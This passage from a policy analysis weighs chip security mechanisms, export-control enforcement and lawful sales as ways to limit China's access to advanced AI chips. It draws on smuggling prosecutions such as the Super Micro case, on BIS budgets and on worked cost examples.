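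The owner controls the computer and may be able to remove the software, but this no longer hides anything once every neocloud has to run it, because a missing report is then a warning sign. While the service was optional, most chips didn't report, so a missing report wasn't suspicious. The warning is useful only if somebody receives it, however. Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to verify their products for BIS audits, and its announcement does not promise BIS a continuous feed. If BIS sees the data only at an audit, a dishonest operator may have months before anyone notices that reports are missing.

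The requirement could also miss the companies that matter most, because a shell company that orders servers through a reseller and never claims to be a cloud provider might not count as a neocloud. Nvidia would do better to attach the condition to the chips, so that whoever ends up with them has to report.

Honest buyers may accept all this if they get something in return. Richard Rudometkin, head of sales at a server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that if Fleet Intelligence helped customers get approval for chips, "then, by all means, we're going to do it". O'Gara and colleagues similarly argue that if the United States could reliably see where chips ended up, it might not need to extend its controls to every country that smugglers pass through. Burga reports that BIS already requires applicants for one type of export authorisation to be able to show that chips have stayed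 in the intended country, and that BIS named delay-based checks as a possible method.

Easier export terms for governed chips also make them easier for front companies to buy, so the government depends more on the chips' own protection. O'Gara and colleagues accept that governments might need extremely high confidence in the technology before relaxing existing controls.

### Is tracking feasible?

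The Semiconductor Industry Association complained in March 2026 that tracking is "potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but Representative Foster's account suggests that its own engineers were less worried. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Foster told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this".

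Foster's account is weak evidence by itself because Nvidia's staff put nothing in writing, the company did not respond when asked to confirm the account, and Foster wants the bill to pass. But 18 days after Foster's interview, Nvidia announced that it would require location checks from cloud companies around the world, which makes it hard to argue that basic tracking is infeasible.

Both sides could be right, because an honest operator can easily report a chip's location, but verifying that location is much harder when the owner wants to cheat. Voltgrid News cites a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be somewhere it is allowed to be. Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America.

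Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that the original 2025 bill did not fit the technical realities of how companies build, deploy and move chips. According to CSIS, that bill would have required location verification within 180 days. Later versions partly address the objection by letting exporters use other methods, but some of these are weaker.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

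The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act by voice vote on 26 March 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), the bill gained urgency from an indictment a week earlier, in which prosecutors alleged that a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro had diverted Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. On 28 June, Huizenga offered a longer version of the Act as an amendment to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

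The June text would make the Commerce Secretary require a "chip security mechanism" on every advanced data-centre chip that leaves the United States or changes hands abroad. The mechanism has to allow reliable verification of whether anyone has diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", such as a country under a US arms embargo. Several methods would qualify:

- regular on-site audits or stocktakes at the approved destination;
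- regular statements from an American company, or another that the Secretary considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips;
- location verification with landmark servers;
- any other method that the Secretary finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

The deadlines run from the day the Act becomes law:

| Deadline | What the Secretary must do |
|---|---|
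| 210 days | Report to Congress on which mechanisms to require |
| 270 days | Publish draft rules |
| 1 year | Issue final rules and require a mechanism on exported chips |
| 2 years, then yearly for three years | Assess whether chips need stronger mechanisms |

The Secretary could then require stronger mechanisms within two years of finishing an assessment. If the first assessment and the decision both took all the time allowed, those requirements would begin four years after the Act became law.

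Audits alone would satisfy the first set of rules. They have a long record in other fields, but a predictable audit is easy to prepare for, as the Malaysian smuggler showed. An operator could also show inspectors dummy servers. If audits are a year apart, chips removed the day after one will not be missed for a year, which is a third of a three-year working life. Random visits would help, and so would daily location checks that inspectors could use to decide where to go.

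The reporting rules also have a gap. Under the June text, the final rules "may include" a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip is still where it should be, or when there is evidence of tampering. If the final rules leave this duty out, investigators might never learn that a chip has stopped responding. The text does let the Secretary keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, much like the registry that IAPS recommended.

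Supporters and critics have also argued over kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. The Center for AI Safety says that the Act "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". The June text is weaker, stating only that nothing in the Act directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to the chip. It does not change the Secretary's other enforcement powers, so a future Secretary might try to require a kill switch under another law.

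The most useful part of the bill for comparing routes may be the requirement that the Secretary's two-year assessment estimate the cost of tampering with chips "at-scale" or getting around their protections. A government needs that estimate before it can decide how much hardening is enough. Unfortunately, it would arrive a year after the first rules took effect.

### What hardware security costs

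The Act would cost the federal government very little. *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office's estimate for the March version, assumes that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff at an average of $240,000 a year each, or $12 million in total between 2026 and 2031. BIS has asked for $215 million more for enforcement in 2027 alone. So the Act would hardly compete with enforcement for money, though it might compete for investigators.

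CBO also expected the cost to private companies to stay below $214 million a year, but that estimate covers only the cost of giving the government information. Requirements attached to an export licence don't count as mandates under the budget rules, because nobody has a right to a licence. The estimate therefore leaves out what chipmakers would spend developing security mechanisms for licensed exports, which could well be the largest cost.

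This cost should be low for location checks, since IAPS estimates that a software scheme would cost under $1 million. Nvidia offers Fleet Intelligence for free. However, CBO may not have expected the bill to have a large effect, because it assumed that "very few" additional people and companies would face penalties.

Hardened chips are a different matter. Ansari compares three ways to build a meter that counts a chip's work and can enforce a limit:

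- **Existing counters.** The H100 already counts its own operations, so adapting its counters would be the cheapest option. But firmware can reach them, and their designers intended them for finding faults, so Ansari considers this the weakest design against an owner who cheats.
- **Blocks across the chip.** Petrie's scattered security blocks would be harder to defeat all at once, but no single tamper-proof casing would protect them.
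- **A separate guarantee processor.** This second processor would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure and supervise everything going in and out of the AI chip. It would be easier to protect physically, but an attacker would have only one target, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

Ansari suggests starting with the existing counters where operators cooperate, and using the enclosed processor where governments need more assurance. Chip space seems to be a minor concern, since Petrie's blocks would take up only about half a percent of an H100. The larger unknowns are engineering time and lost speed. If supervision slowed a $30,000 chip by 5 percent, the buyer would lose about $1,500 worth of computing power. Over a million chips, the loss would be $1.5 billion, far more than the government would spend on the programme.

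### Why the work may have to start early

CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years covers only developing adequate hardware security. According to Ansari, CNAS allowed another four years for the new chips to spread widely enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years. If work began in January 2027, hardened chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. O'Gara and colleagues conclude that technical research "cannot be purely reactive", and that researchers should now prepare tools that governments can later choose whether to use.

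Meanwhile, companies keep buying chips without these features. Suppose sales start at 1 million chips in year 1 and double every year, and each chip stays in service for three years. The table compares adding security features from year 3 with adding them from year 4. All figures are invented and in millions of chips.

| End of year | Chips in service | Ungoverned, if features start in year 3 | Ungoverned, if features start in year 4 |
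|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 14 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 28 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 56 | 0 | 0 |

A year's delay doubles the number of ungoverned chips left at each stage of the changeover. For instance, after one year of governed sales, 3 million remain without the delay and 6 million with it.

More generally, if sales grow by a factor of g each year and chips last L years, the governed share of all chips in service after k years of governed sales is:

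share = (1 − g⁻ᵏ) / (1 − g⁻ᴸ)

With sales doubling each year and chips lasting three years, the governed share is 57 percent after one year and 86 percent after two. If sales stayed flat, it would be 33 and 67 percent. Fast growth therefore speeds up the changeover in percentage terms, but it also means that more ungoverned chips are sold during each year of delay.

Even 86 percent may not be enough, because in the early-start case 2 million ungoverned chips are still in service at that point, 20 times what a buyer who wants 100,000 needs. If such a buyer can get them cheaply, nobody will bother to break a governed chip. But most of those chips belong to companies that are using them. A smuggler who orders new chips from a reseller would get governed ones from the first day of the new rules, so hardening could affect the smuggling of new chips long before the last old chips wore out.

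The argument from lead time also depends on tampering one day becoming the cheapest route. If remote access stays cheaper for ten years, chips hardened in 2032 will be obsolete before anyone has reason to attack them. As a rough calculation, suppose early research costs a government $100 million, and being ready on time would be worth $600 million if tampering did become the cheapest route. The research is then worth funding if the chance of that is greater than one in six.

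That reasoning is a better argument for early research than for an early mandate, because research costs far less than redesigning every chip and still removes much of the delay. It doesn't apply to location checks, because a firmware update can add them to many chips already in service. A government that put off location verification for a year would lose that year's detections, but it wouldn't end up with another generation of chips it couldn't track.

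Ansari gives another reason to hurry. Governments can impose hardware rules fairly easily while a few companies in friendly countries make nearly all advanced chips, but that opportunity is shrinking over about the same period that the development work would take.

### Attacks on one chip at a time

Physical attacks are slow to repeat. Suppose one skilled technician needs four hours to open a chip, change it and test it. For 100,000 chips, that is 400,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 200 people. A Chinese technology company could afford 200 people, but it would struggle to keep them secret and would lose part of the chips' useful life while it waited. It could avoid that delay with a stolen signing key or a software flaw common to all the chips.

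A state could also pay for slow attacks, and no chipmaker can promise to keep a state out forever. Ansari therefore asks only that tampering by a state leave evidence, following the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors countries' nuclear material.

With this standard, large-scale tampering becomes easier to catch than small-scale tampering. If a state has altered a fraction p of its chips and inspectors examine n chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is:

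1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and inspectors examine 50 at random. If the operator has altered 1,000 of them, inspectors have a 99.5 percent chance of finding at least one. If the operator has altered only ten, the chance is about 5 percent. Inspectors can tolerate missing the small cases because frontier AI takes very large numbers of chips.

The calculation assumes that every altered chip shows traces and that the operator can't steer inspectors towards unaltered ones. It also assumes that inspectors can reach the chips. A treaty or the terms of sale might guarantee access to chips in a Malaysian data centre, but not to chips that a smuggler has already taken into China.

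## The case for funding enforcement first

In the smuggling cases that US prosecutors have described so far, people set up front companies, sent shipments through South-East Asia, changed labels and lied to inspectors, according to the indictments. None of them needed to defeat a chip's protections. The case for funding enforcement first is that agents, licence checks and audits soon make these methods more expensive. By June 2026, agents BIS had hired since October 2025 were already working on cases, according to Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026), a law firm's advice to exporters. Hardened chips would not be widespread before 2032. Agents who go after front companies also make renting and tampering more expensive, since buyers use fronts for those too.

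### What prosecutors have alleged and proved

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) lists five federal prosecutions with a total of 14 defendants. Some have pleaded guilty, but many of the claims are still allegations.

In October 2025, Alan Hao Hsu and Hsu's company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports in the Houston case. According to the Department of Justice, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips. Prosecutors allege that Nvidia's markings were removed at a US warehouse and the goods relabelled with a brand that doesn't exist. The Wire China reports that two other men have pleaded not guilty.

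Prosecutors in Tampa, Florida, charged four people in November 2025 with conspiring to export Nvidia chips to China (Department of Justice, *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*). The buyer on paper was allegedly Janford Realtor, a property company that had never completed a deal. According to Fortune (2025), the indictment describes one defendant as the owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia chips. If so, the group had a supplier whose orders would not have looked odd.

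In a Los Angeles case, goods left the country with valid-looking papers for Malaysia or Singapore, and prosecutors said that neither destination needed a licence at the time. A customs officer who opened one of the boxes would have had little reason to hold it. The case is perhaps the best evidence for licensing as an enforcement tool, because a licence application requires the seller to tell BIS who the buyer is before the chips leave. BIS's November 2026 rule now requires a licence for both countries unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

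Other governments have begun to prosecute too. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China.

Court records are useful for learning how smugglers work, but they are poor evidence that smuggling is the cheapest way to get access to American chips. Prosecutors can charge only illegal conduct that someone has discovered. Chinese companies could lawfully rent American chips abroad until BIS changed the rules in November, so rentals would rarely appear in criminal cases, even if they were common. Tampering would also rarely appear, because very few chips had protections worth attacking.

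### The Super Micro case

The largest case concerns Super Micro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors filed the indictment on 17 March 2026 and a court unsealed it two days later, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The indictment charges three people, but not the company itself: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker.

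The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang directed executives at "Company-1", a company in South-East Asia, to order servers as if for its own use, and that it bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. Many of the servers allegedly went from the United States to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan, then to Company-1, and on to China after a shipping firm repacked them in unmarked boxes. False documents allegedly persuaded Super Micro's staff that Company-1 was the final user.

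Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of servers reached China this way between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. If a server costs $40,000 for each AI chip inside it, that is nearly 13,000 chips, more than five times the Malaysian shipment CNAS described.

The alleged scheme got past an audit in August 2025, when Super Micro's compliance team inspected Company-1's stock and recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors say the team was looking at dummies, non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. In December, Sun and another broker allegedly moved serial-number stickers onto some of the same dummies before a Commerce Department inspection. Prosecutors also allege that Sun answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. Surveillance cameras recorded the preparations. In its announcement, the Justice Department did not say what first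 made investigators suspicious.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The written plea agreement, which EconoTimes dates to 12 November, requires Sun to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, as Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reported, and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large in Taiwan. Sun's plea establishes only Sun's guilt, and prosecutors still have to prove their case against Liaw.

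If the allegations are true, inspections made smuggling more expensive. Somebody had to obtain thousands of replica servers, rent a warehouse and arrange the replicas convincingly, and these preparations gave prosecutors some of their best evidence. But the alleged scheme began around October 2023, and the audit that prosecutors describe did not take place until nearly two years later.

### What sellers failed to notice

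Sellers are responsible for much of the work of checking buyers. They lose revenue whenever they turn a customer away, so they have a reason not to check too closely.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, seems to have passed checks that it should have failed. McGuire (2026) summarises the New York Times's findings in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* In November 2023, three weeks after the United States blocked chip sales to companies with headquarters in China, Megaspeed's ownership passed to a newly created Singaporean company. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and no experience of running a data centre, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It later bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, and the sellers needed no licence because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper.

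Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he could not answer for whom his customers sold to. Investigators have not yet established what Nvidia knew. But even if Nvidia knew nothing, orders for billions of dollars' worth of chips from a company with $5.7 million in the bank should raise questions about who is paying. McGuire calls the affair a "massive compliance failure" and a warning against leaving enforcement to private companies.

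The Super Micro indictment points to another weakness in relying on sellers. If a co-founder and a regional manager did help the buyer, the compliance team was trying to catch people who knew how its checks worked and could influence which orders the company approved.

### Chinese-owned firms inside the United States

One of Megaspeed's main suppliers had been Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Companies can sell AI chips to Aivres without a licence because, as McGuire explains, US export controls do not prohibit sales to Chinese firms in the United States.

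The controls apply when chips leave the United States or change hands abroad, so they do not cover a delivery from one Californian warehouse to another. A Chinese-owned firm can therefore buy chips in the United States as freely as any other customer, even though the controls cover sales to Chinese-headquartered firms in countries such as Malaysia.

The firm would need to consider the export rules only if it later shipped the chips abroad. Until November 2026, it could have sold them to a company in Singapore without a licence, provided that the company was not Chinese on paper. The November rule adds a check on such sales to Singapore and four other countries. The firm can still buy the chips without permission from BIS, and can still keep them in an American data centre for a Chinese parent company to use.

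Closing this gap would cost far less than hiring hundreds of agents, though it might take a new law, because the existing controls deal with exports. The first check would also happen while the chips and the seller are both within reach of American courts. The main burden would fall on Chinese-owned firms with ordinary uses for the chips, because they would have to apply for permission and wait.

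### How much BIS can do now

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a small staff to police exports ranging from aircraft parts to machine tools. In mid-2025, it had about 150 criminal investigators and 12 officers abroad, according to its *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Its field agents had an average of 23 cases each, while agents who do similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations typically have six to ten.

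BIS also makes end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that goods are where the buyer said they would be. In the previous fiscal year, it completed about 1,440 checks in 60 countries, an average of about 24 per country for all controlled products.

BIS has grown since then and wants to grow much faster. The table combines figures from that budget document with later ones from *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), the BIS head's July testimony to Congress, and *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026).

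| | 2024–25 | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole BIS budget | $191 million | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $86 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement posts | 247 | 299 | 669 |
| Officers abroad | 12 | 25 | 65 |

The request would fund 1,077 posts across the agency, including existing ones. The new posts would include 290 agents, 40 officers abroad, 57 analysts and 38 engineers, who would help identify controlled goods and testify in court.

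Hiring more agents could substantially reduce the number of cases each one handles. In 2025, 150 investigators with 23 cases each would have had 3,450 cases in total. BIS asked then for 193 more agents, which would have cut the average to about ten and more than doubled the time an agent could give each case. The average would fall less if the new agents opened new cases, though that might be the better use of them.

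Congress has not yet granted the 2027 increase. The House Appropriations Committee included the full $450 million in its bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's November draft, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), would provide $414 million. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) indicates that federal agencies are running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. Stopgap laws usually hold agencies to roughly the previous year's funding, so BIS probably can't start most of this hiring yet.

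The request also omits part of what an enforcement-first policy would need because, as Sheppard Mullin points out, it does not address the existing backlog of licence applications. The November rule will add to that backlog by requiring licences for more countries. Without more licensing staff, BIS will have to keep honest buyers waiting or give each application less attention. Kessler told Congress that under the previous administration "licenses were being rubber-stamped". If that happens again, a licence requirement will do little to stop front companies.

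### Deterrence as arithmetic

A smuggler deciding whether a deal is worth the risk can compare the profit with the expected penalty:

expected penalty = chance of being caught × penalty if caught

Suppose, using invented figures, that a middleman sells 1,000 smuggled chips, each for $6,000 above the normal price, the markup in the earlier example. Front companies and shipping cost $1,000 per chip, leaving a profit of $5 million. Getting caught would cost the middleman $20 million, counting fines, seized goods, legal fees and whatever the middleman would pay to stay out of prison.

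| Chance of being caught | Penalty if caught | Expected penalty | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 million | $2 million | $3 million |
| 20% | $20 million | $4 million | $1 million |
| 10% | $40 million | $4 million | $1 million |
| 20% | $40 million | $8 million | −$3 million |

Doubling either the chance of detection or the penalty leaves the deal profitable, but doubling both makes it a loss. More agents and heavier penalties are complements because doubling the chance of detection adds $2 million to the expected penalty when the penalty is $20 million, but $4 million when it is $40 million.

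The middleman could respond by charging more, so enforcement can raise a buyer's costs even if every shipment still arrives. To break even in the last row, the middleman would have to raise the markup from $6,000 to $9,000 per chip. If smuggling was the buyer's cheapest route, the floor would rise by $3,000, or by less if another route became cheaper first.

Deterrence depends on how likely smugglers think they are to be caught, and a well-publicised arrest can raise that estimate within a day. This is a large part of the case for acting through enforcement first. A new agent may take a year to finish an investigation, but a broker who reads about Sun's guilty plea can raise prices or leave the trade the same day.

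### Are the penalties large enough?

Kessler says too many businesses used to see export controls as "a cost of doing business", and the small penalties at the time explain why. BIS imposed $16 million in penalties across all kinds of violations in 2024 and $324 million in 2025. By July 2026, it had imposed twice as much in administrative penalties as in all of 2025.

Even the new totals are small compared with the largest alleged scheme. At the example's 20 percent markup, smugglers would make $500 million on $2.5 billion worth of servers. A fine equal to all those BIS imposed in 2025 would take about two-thirds of that, even if the smugglers were certain to be caught. At a 20 percent chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $2.5 billion for the expected fine to outweigh the markup.

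The law allows fines on that scale, since a civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction. But they are hard to collect from a shell company with a rented warehouse, which can close instead of paying. BIS's biggest recent penalties fell on established companies that have money and want to keep trading. It imposed $252 million on Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, and $95 million on Cadence, which makes chip-design software.

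Prison may worry brokers more. Conspiring to violate the export-control law carries a sentence of up to 20 years. But that maximum is the same for 1,000 chips as for 50,000, so someone who has already accepted the risk has less reason to stop at 1,000. The threat of prison also deters only people whom American police might arrest. Chang has been out of reach since the indictment, and a buyer who stays in China faces little risk of being tried in Manhattan.

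Super Micro's history is some evidence against deterrence. The company had already been in trouble over export controls, according to Fortune (2026), and the alleged scheme went ahead anyway. This evidence is weak, because the earlier violation was the company's and the new charges are against individuals.

### Do agents pay for themselves?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress in April 2026 that new agents would bring in more in fines than they cost, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Sheppard Mullin quotes his estimate that agents bring in "between 3 and 10 times their cost" each year. The request comes to roughly $500,000 per new agent, so each would have to generate between $1.5 million and $5 million a year to match his estimate.

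BIS's long-run average is within that range, at more than $3.3 million per agent per year since 2012, but the income varies widely from year to year. In the fiscal year before the 2025 budget document, civil and criminal fines came to about $11.5 million, or some $77,000 for each of the 150 investigators. In the first six and a half months of fiscal 2026, BIS imposed $258 million in civil penalties, almost all of which could have come from the Applied Materials settlement. Hiring 290 more agents would not necessarily produce another settlement of that size every year.

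Revenue is also an odd way to judge this programme. If enforcement deters smugglers, there will be fewer violations to fine, so revenue will fall even though the agents are doing their job well. Congress would do better to track how much smugglers charge for a chip. If the price rises after BIS hires more agents, they are probably having an effect, although a chip shortage could also raise it.

### Cheap companies and slow courts

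Closing front companies achieves little by itself. If a new shell company costs $5,000 and handles 2,000 chips, it adds $2.50 to the cost of each chip. BIS could put one company a week on the Entity List without making smuggling noticeably more expensive.

The people in a smuggling operation are harder to replace than its shell companies. A buyer can register another company in a few days, but a large operation also needs someone who can get a big order approved while chips are scarce. In Tampa that person was allegedly a licensed distributor, and at Super Micro a board member and co-founder. So new enforcement agents will probably raise the route cost most if they concentrate on suppliers, brokers and insiders, and use the shell companies mainly to find them.

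Court cases against those people can last longer than the chips' useful life. The Super Micro scheme allegedly began around October 2023. The indictment came 29 months later, Liaw is due in court 43 months after the alleged start, and Sun's sentencing is due at 47 months. A chip with a three-year useful life that reached China in the scheme's first months would be obsolete before either date in 2027. Prosecutors can also lose, and in one of the five cases a court has excluded key evidence.

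Investigators can sometimes move much faster. Hsu's exports in the Houston case ran from October 2024 to May 2025, and Hsu pleaded guilty that October. An arrest can also disrupt a supply network long before a trial. The delay matters more for deterrence, because people worry less about a penalty that may be four years away. David Peters, who runs enforcement at BIS, has asked Congress to extend the time limit for bringing export-control cases from five years to ten, according to Torres. This would help with complicated cases but would not speed any of them up.

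### Knowing which servers are real

More agents would not necessarily have caught the dummy servers. Super Micro's auditors counted 2,107 machines, and there may well have been that many in the warehouse, but the auditors had no way to tell whether the machines were the right ones. A second team using the same methods would have had the same problem.

If BIS increased its officers abroad from 12 to 65 and its checks grew in proportion, it would make about 7,800 checks a year instead of 1,440. Most would still be visits to warehouses and offices, spread over every controlled product. Officers would need a way to choose which data centres to visit, and evidence on arrival that did not come from the buyer.

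Location verification could supply both. If the servers in this case had reported their location every day, investigators would have had a reason to visit soon after the shipments left. For any that left in April, that would have been months before the August audit. The dummies could not have sent those reports in the servers' place. The enforcement-first argument is therefore stronger against tamper-resistant hardware than against location-reporting software.

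Inspectors can get some of the same evidence without new technology by picking servers at random and asking the operator to run a program on them. This would have exposed the dummies in an afternoon, though it would not show where the servers went the next day.

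## The case that outside substitutes limit both

Sceptics point to three alternatives to restricted chips that neither chip security nor enforcement affects. Chinese developers can find algorithms that need less computing power, buy the American chips that the US government agrees to sell, or use Chinese chips, such as those made by Huawei, the country's leading AI chip designer. If any of these is cheap and widely available, it limits what chip security and enforcement can achieve, even together.

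### How an outside option caps the floor

Let c₀ be what the outside option adds to the normal price of the same amount of computing power. Adding it to the earlier formula gives:

floor = min{c₁(x₁), c₂(x₂), …, cₙ(xₙ), c₀}

Spending on the evasion routes doesn't change c₀, so the floor can never rise above it.

The United States, for example, charges a 25 percent tariff on H200 chips that pass through the country on their way to China. On a $30,000 chip, that is $7,500 if the buyer bears all of it. The table assumes Chinese companies could buy as many H200s as they liked on those terms, and adds this option to the earlier example, in which renting cost 5, tampering 8 and smuggling 10, in thousands of dollars per chip.

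| Policy | Floor without lawful sales | Floor with lawful sales at 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 | 5 |
| Double the protection | 5 | 5 |
| Police remote access | 8 | 7.5 |
| Both | 10 | 7.5 |

Without lawful sales, hardening the chips added 2 once the government had policed rentals. Now that lawful sales are allowed, it adds nothing, because a buyer would pay the tariff rather than pay 8 to tamper. Even if a government balanced its spending perfectly, raising the cost of all three evasion routes to 10, it would waste whatever it spent raising them past 7.5.

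But the cap applies only to as many chips as the outside option can supply. A company that wants 100,000 chips and can buy 20,000 legally must still evade the controls to get the other 80,000, or go without those chips.

### What the H200 policy allows

The US government sets the terms of lawful sales and has changed them several times. It banned sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and reversed the ban a few months later, according to the legal-affairs site Lawfare. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 too. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20.

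The January 2026 rule put this into effect. It covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP, the measure of computing power in US chip rules) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. To get case-by-case review, BIS requires that:

- the chip is already on sale in the United States, and exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers;
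- total shipments of the product to China and Macau are no more than 50 percent of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States;
- the buyer checks its own customers and prevents unauthorised remote use, and the exporter lists any remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran or five other places;
- an independent American laboratory tests samples in the United States before export.

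Only exports from the United States qualify. Nvidia's supplier makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips must first enter the United States, and the tariff applies at that point, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Sales to Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries still face a presumption of denial.

The volume limit is generous. If American customers had received 2 million H200s, Nvidia could send 1 million to China. Tang and Tran cite an estimate of just under 1 million, which is more than twice the number of comparable chips they say Chinese factories were likely to make in 2026.

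The conditions on customers are harder to enforce. As Tang and Tran point out, a buyer can move chips after import or hide the real user behind a shell company, and American officials have little power to investigate inside China. Governed chips could help because an issuer could refuse to renew a chip's operating licence if the buyer broke the terms. Lawful sales therefore reduce the value of hardening chips against smuggling, but they also give hardening a new use in enforcing the conditions of sale.

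### What Nvidia actually sold

On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) made the licence records public. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that by 11 May, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD, about a quarter of the 3.4 million the two companies had asked to sell. Tencent and its subsidiaries could buy 150,000, more than the 100,000 that James had reported, and the internet company Alibaba could buy 75,000. The Pentagon says both Tencent and Alibaba have ties to the Chinese military.

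The rejected or undecided applications matter as much as the approvals. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. If BIS had approved every application and the chips had arrived, few Chinese companies would have needed to smuggle chips of that class.

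However, Nvidia sold only $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and then stopped shipping them. At $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, or a tenth of the number approved. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Unless those chips were priced far below $30,000, most of them can't be part of the $2.4 billion, so Nvidia probably hadn't yet counted them as sales.

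Lawful purchase limits the value of tamper-resistant chips and export-control enforcement much less than the American rule suggests, because the American and Chinese governments must both agree to each sale. China's import limits, which are meant to protect its own chip industry, have had some of the same effect as American export controls. But this could change quickly because so many chips are already in Hong Kong.

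American officials disagree about what to do next. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that the older chips needed no further restrictions. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say Kessler pressed BIS staff to speed up approvals.

### The proposed ban on newer chips

BIS still applies a presumption of denial to chips above the January limits, such as Nvidia's Blackwell line. The AI Overwatch Act would ban their sale to China by law. A House committee approved a version 42 to 2 in January 2026, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). That version included a two-year ban on Blackwell sales to China and would have let Congress block other chip exports to adversaries. The version now heading for the annual defence bill would bar Blackwell-class sales to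 China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months and leave the H200 under case-by-case review, Faisal reports.

The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), the bill's Senate sponsor, describes the ban as affirming President Trump's existing policy. If so, the ban would not make Blackwell chips more expensive for a Chinese buyer today. It would stop the administration from agreeing to sell them. Such sales would lower c₀ for the most powerful chips and make both hardening and enforcement less useful.

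That assurance would not last long enough for anyone planning chip security. An 18-month ban that began in December 2026 would end in mid-2028, about four years before hardened chips could be widespread. A chipmaker could spend years making Blackwell's successors hard to tamper with, and a later administration could then allow them to be sold openly to China.

### Can better algorithms replace chips?

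*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that export controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, for three reasons. Smuggling is reportedly widespread and hard to stop. Developers increasingly improve models by making algorithms more efficient, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it released a strong model at far lower cost than its American competitors. And a country may gain more by putting AI to use quickly than by having the best model, especially as smaller models become good enough for particular jobs.

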